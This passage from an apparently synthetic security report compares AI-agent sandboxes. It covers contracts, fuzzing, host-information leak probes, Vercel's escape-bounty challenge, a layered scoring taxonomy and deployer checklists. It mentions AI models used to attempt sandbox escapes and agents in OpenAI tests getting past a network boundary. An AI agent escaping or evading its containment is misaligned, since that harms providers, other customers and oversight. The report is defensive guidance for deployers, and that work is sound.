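The contract determines who bears the cost of a sandbox escape. Standard cloud terms often do not promise that the service is secure, exclude indirect losses, and limit the provider's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Service credits for downtime do not compensate a customer whose data leaked while the service stayed up.

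The contract's definition of a security incident also affects when the provider must notify customers. If it covers only confirmed theft, the provider may say nothing about an escape when the logs cannot show what the attacker read. A more useful clause covers possible exposure, sets a deadline for notice and requires the provider to hand over the relevant logs.

### Fuzzing, and flaws that nobody has looked for

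Andronchik and Lokhmakov divide isolation engines and the Linux kernel into three tiers by how much fuzzing outsiders can see.

gVisor and the Linux kernel are in the top tier. Fuzzers run against both continuously and publish what they find on a public dashboard. Cloud Hypervisor and runc are in the middle, with fuzzers in their code but no continuous run by the project itself. Firecracker and libkrun are at the bottom because neither project has a public fuzzer.

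runc's place is debatable. It has two fuzzing targets in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source projects' fuzzers for them, so outside machines may well be testing those parts continuously. Andronchik and Lokhmakov object that such an arrangement can break without the project noticing.

None of the three microVM engines in the study, including Firecracker, has continuous public fuzzing. The study's earlier notes credited Firecracker with continuous fuzzing and estimated that it had found about 60% of the engine's known flaws. When the authors examined the code, they found only an option that makes Firecracker behave predictably when someone else fuzzes it. The authors acknowledge that AWS probably fuzzes Firecracker internally, but customers cannot see how much or how often.

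The authors also traced how people found five recent flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor, and could not credit any of them to a fuzzer. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because developers often fix what a fuzzer finds without giving it a CVE number, so the flaws that get one are disproportionately those the fuzzer missed. But PwnEscape stayed in the kernel for 18 years despite all the fuzzing there. A public dashboard shows that an engine is being fuzzed, but the engine can still have serious flaws that fuzzing misses.

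libkrun, the engine behind microsandbox, has no published CVEs at all. Its code may have no serious flaws, its developers may have fixed some without announcing them, or nobody may have searched very hard. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the last is most likely. libkrun has about 72,000 lines of code, not far short of Firecracker's 85,000, but only 2,100 stars on GitHub (a rough sign of how many developers follow a project) against Firecracker's 34,200. They also found no academic study of its security.

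They also call this "the riskiest posture in the set" for undiscovered flaws, which is more than the evidence supports. Elsewhere they say that the risk is unmeasured and that nobody should assume it is high or low, which is the better reading. A customer considering microsandbox could pay for an independent review, or keep anything valuable out of it until somebody else has paid for one.

### What a sandbox gives away about its host

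Providers rarely advertise whether code in a sandbox can learn facts about the physical machine underneath. The study also tested this directly, by running 28 probes inside each of five products.

| Product | Leaks out of 28 probes | What the code could learn |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0 | Nothing that these probes detected |
| microsandbox | 0 | Nothing that these probes detected |
| arrakis | 1 | The processor model |
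| gVisor | 2 | Total memory and the machine's product name |
| Daytona | 10 | All of the above, plus the kernel version, processor microcode, interrupt list and four kinds of disk information |

These leaks help an attacker prepare, though none of them exposes another customer's files. The kernel and microcode versions together suggest which hardware fixes the host lacks, and on a rented server the product name can identify the cloud company. Daytona also revealed the disks' serial numbers, which stay the same for years. Someone who opened many sandboxes could use them to work out which ones shared a host.

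The counts are approximate. One of Daytona's disk results changed between runs, depending on leftover network disks on the host, so an earlier run would have given a count of nine. E2B's zero includes one inconclusive probe and two files that the code could not read. arrakis's single leak comes from a setting that an operator can change, while most of Daytona's come from sharing a kernel. The results apply to default, self-hosted installations in May 2026, and the hosted services may differ.

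### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

Vercel (2026) invited researchers to break its Sandbox service between 18 August and 1 September 2026, and offered up to $1 million in total. It would pay at most $50,000 for one report, for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data, so it would have had to accept at least 20 reports to spend the whole sum. The lowest tier paid $1,000 to $5,000.

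The scope covered more than escapes to the host. Researchers could earn a reward for getting from the microVM to the host, or for reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox. They could also earn one for getting past the firewall, which runs on the host, for instance by contacting a destination the customer had not approved or retrieving a key that the firewall was meant to keep outside the microVM. Vercel excluded escapes from the inner container that reached only the guest's operating system. It also required a working demonstration on a live sandbox, so a flaw found only by reading code did not qualify.

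The challenge's best-known result is PwnEscape, which earned Paulos Yibelo the full $50,000. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* places the fault in the host kernel, so the challenge exposed a flaw that examining Firecracker alone would have missed.

Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an AI model without safeguards to attack the same service. The model mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but failed to escape. Yibelo's team, using a different model and its own expertise, then found a way to escape. A provider that had stopped after the first test could truthfully have advertised that a capable AI had tried to break out and failed.

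The challenge is limited evidence. It lasted two weeks, and Vercel judged the reports itself. The reward was also small for such a flaw. Cybernews notes that Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, another escape from a Linux virtual machine, so a researcher might take a comparable finding elsewhere. Vercel's chief technology officer agreed that flaws affecting the whole industry deserve larger rewards and suggested a shared fund. The announced scope also excluded the route April's intruders took through an employee's account.

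Vercel promised to publish the techniques and fixes afterwards, as it had with *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, which shared lessons from an earlier challenge. The most useful figure for a customer would be the number of valid reports at each boundary, because one famous escape doesn't show how many people got past the firewall.

It would be a mistake to mark Vercel down for a flaw that other companies' hosts shared, and to prefer a provider that has no reported flaws but whose sandbox nobody has tested. The challenge is still a reason not to treat a microVM as unbreakable when deciding what to put in it.

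### Layer scores and separate measurements

The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, scores a sandbox on seven layers rather than giving it a single overall judgment. The layers are isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength and another from 0 to 3 for granularity, or how finely a user can adjust the control.

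TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains the strength scale. A control that the code can ignore scores 1. A control that the code cannot bypass from inside, but an operator could reconfigure, scores 2. A control that the kernel enforces, and that nobody can lift once it applies, scores 3. A control scores the maximum of 4 when the protected thing is absent from the sandbox, as when a sandbox has no network device. A product's strength scores, written in order, form its "fingerprint".

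Under the taxonomy, a sandbox counts as addressing data theft if it scores at least 2 for files, network and credentials. Few products are strong at every layer, so a deployer can combine several and take the highest score at each. SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a guide to applying the taxonomy, includes a checklist for choosing combinations.

Both rules can mislead. Coder's chief executive estimated that the network boundary in OpenAI's July tests scored 2, which would satisfy the network part of the rule, but the agents got through it. Taking the highest score assumes that one product never weakens another, but Daytona's runner weakened runc. The strength scale also rates the type of mechanism and not its condition, so an outdated microVM with two published flaws scores the same as a patched one.

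Most of the 26 products' scores come from documentation. The project marks the unverified scores and supplies a probe for testing a real sandbox, so the scores should become more reliable as people use it. Coder's chief executive points out that no layer covers the response after containment fails, such as shutting agents down or replacing keys, and that the logging score does not measure how long a person takes to notice an alarm.

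Andronchik and Lokhmakov ask four separate questions about each product: how well it resists escape, how much sandboxed code can learn about the host, whether operators can add protection, and whether fixes arrive. They decline to combine the results into an overall score. An average would make Daytona, which has current patches but weak settings, look much like arrakis, which has a sound system-call filter but an old engine, and would hide the problem that each operator has to solve.

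Like the taxonomy, a fingerprint keeps its seven numbers separate, so the two approaches are more similar than they first appear. They differ more in coverage and evidence. The taxonomy includes network rules, credentials and logging, which the study leaves out, but the study measured what it reports. A deployer could use the taxonomy to decide what to ask a provider, and give more weight to answers backed by measurements. It should then set a minimum for each layer, because strong isolation from the host does not make up for an exposed key.

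### The same questions for four providers

In the table, "Ask" marks a point to raise with the provider, which may already answer it in its documentation or contract.

| Question | E2B | Modal | Daytona | Vercel Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which engine? | Firecracker | gVisor, by Modal's own past description | Shared kernel or microVM, depending on the product | Firecracker, with a container inside |
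| Which version? | Not public for the hosted service | Ask | Ask; the code has been private since June 2026 | Ask; Vercel maintains the host kernel itself |
| Who shares the host? | Other customers, with separate guest kernels | Ask | Ask | Other customers, with separate guest kernels |
| Which defaults? | Self-hosted VMM ran as root in May 2026; ask about the hosted service | Ask whether a new application requires a login | Self-hosted containers were privileged in May 2026; ask about the hosted service | Ask what the firewall allows before the customer sets any rules |
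| Which exceptions? | Ask how hosted and self-hosted versions differ | Ask how GPU sandboxes reach the host's driver | Ask which products share a kernel | Firewall checks TCP and name lookups; ask about other traffic |
| What does it owe after a failure? | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

Vercel describes its boundary most fully, largely because it had to write rules for people who would be paid to break through it. This detail makes its claims easier to test but provides little evidence about whether its boundary is stronger than E2B's, which uses the same engine. A customer evaluating Daytona has to settle the first row before the other rows are much use.

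The question about defaults arises for Modal because OpenAI's agents used a Modal customer's open application in July. A customer who accepts that Modal's platform worked correctly may still want to know whether it would warn about an application that is open in this way.

The bottom row should come from the contract. A customer can send every provider the same questions and ask for the written answers to form part of the agreement, although a small customer may lack the bargaining power to insist. In the study, an inconclusive test counts as neither a pass nor a failure, and a provider's silence should be treated the same way. Whether to use a provider that doesn't answer depends on what the sandbox will hold.

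### Checks a deployer can run

Several checks need only an ordinary script that inspects its environment from inside the sandbox. These checks don't attack anything, and they can reveal a misconfiguration before the sandbox handles real data.

- Print the kernel version with the command `uname -a`. On a self-hosted machine, the same version inside and outside usually means a shared kernel. A different version does not prove that there is a virtual machine, because gVisor reports a version of its own (in the study, "4.19.0-gvisor").
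- Read the script's own status file in /proc, which shows whether a seccomp filter applies and which capabilities the process has. Full capabilities are a warning sign in a container, but they can be normal for root inside a microVM.
- List the shared folders, the devices and the names of the environment variables. A Docker socket, a KVM device or a variable named after a cloud key needs an explanation.
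- With network access supposedly off, try to open a web page on a domain the deployer owns, then separately try to look up a name under that domain. The second test would have caught the gap in AWS's description.
- Save a marker file, end the session and look for the file in the next one. Repeat this with two test accounts if the service has several clients.

A deployer who runs the host can also check whether containers are privileged, which user the VMM runs as, and whether the VMM's version appears in a published advisory. On a hosted service, tests should stay within the deployer's own sandboxes and domains. A test that tries to cross the sandbox boundary needs the provider's permission because it could disrupt other customers.

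Passing these checks shows only how one sandbox was set up when it was tested, so they are worth repeating after an upgrade and for every type of sandbox in use, including any with a GPU.

### One developer with harmless data

Suppose a developer wants an agent to analyse sales figures that their company has already published. It would do no harm if another of the provider's customers read the spreadsheet, so the developer doesn't need a SOC 2 report or a negotiated contract. A patched container with restricted settings is probably enough.

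An evaluation must establish what the code can reach besides the files it is given. On a laptop, this means shared folders, keys and control interfaces such as the Docker socket. If the developer cannot list them, the deployment should stop, because code given a harmless spreadsheet may also have access to the company's source code. The developer should also briefly check the spreadsheet, since a hidden sheet may contain customers' names.

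Network access should be off, even though the data is public, because an agent that follows a planted instruction could use the sandbox to attack somebody else. On a hosted service, a spending limit keeps runaway code from producing a large bill.

With those limits in place, the developer can reasonably leave open questions such as who shares a hosted machine or exactly which Firecracker version it runs, as long as the sandbox never receives anything more valuable. The developer needs to revisit the decision when somebody connects the agent to a live database.

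### A service that holds its customers' keys

Suppose a company runs the same kind of analysis for 300 clients, each of which supplies a key to its own sales database. Anyone can open an account, so the company should assume one of its clients is an attacker. A standard container on a shared host would be hard to justify.

The company should stop if it cannot find out, for every type of sandbox it uses, which boundary separates one client's code from another's and when the provider last patched that boundary. An answer such as "enterprise-grade isolation" counts as no answer. The company must also check that its own application never reuses one client's sandbox for another client.

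A company also should not deploy if the provider hasn't committed to notifying it of a breach, because it and its clients might not learn that they had to revoke the database keys. The company needs that notice within hours. When Vercel discovered April's breach, it told affected customers to replace their credentials immediately and warned them that deleting a project would not make stolen keys harmless.

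A company using a sandbox can reduce what an escape would expose by giving each client a separate, short-lived key that can read only the necessary tables. Vercel's firewall can keep these keys outside the microVM, but it runs on the host, so code that took over the host might be able to reach them. The keys' narrow permissions would still limit what that code could read with them.

The contract probably won't cover the full loss. Suppose the company pays the provider $2,000 a month, the contract limits liability to a year's fees, and an incident costs $1,000 per client to investigate and repair. With 300 clients, the total would be $300,000 and the provider would owe at most $24,000, leaving the company to cover $276,000. The company can still accept a low limit if it has insurance or can afford the difference. Otherwise, it should start with fewer clients or leave their keys out of the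 service.
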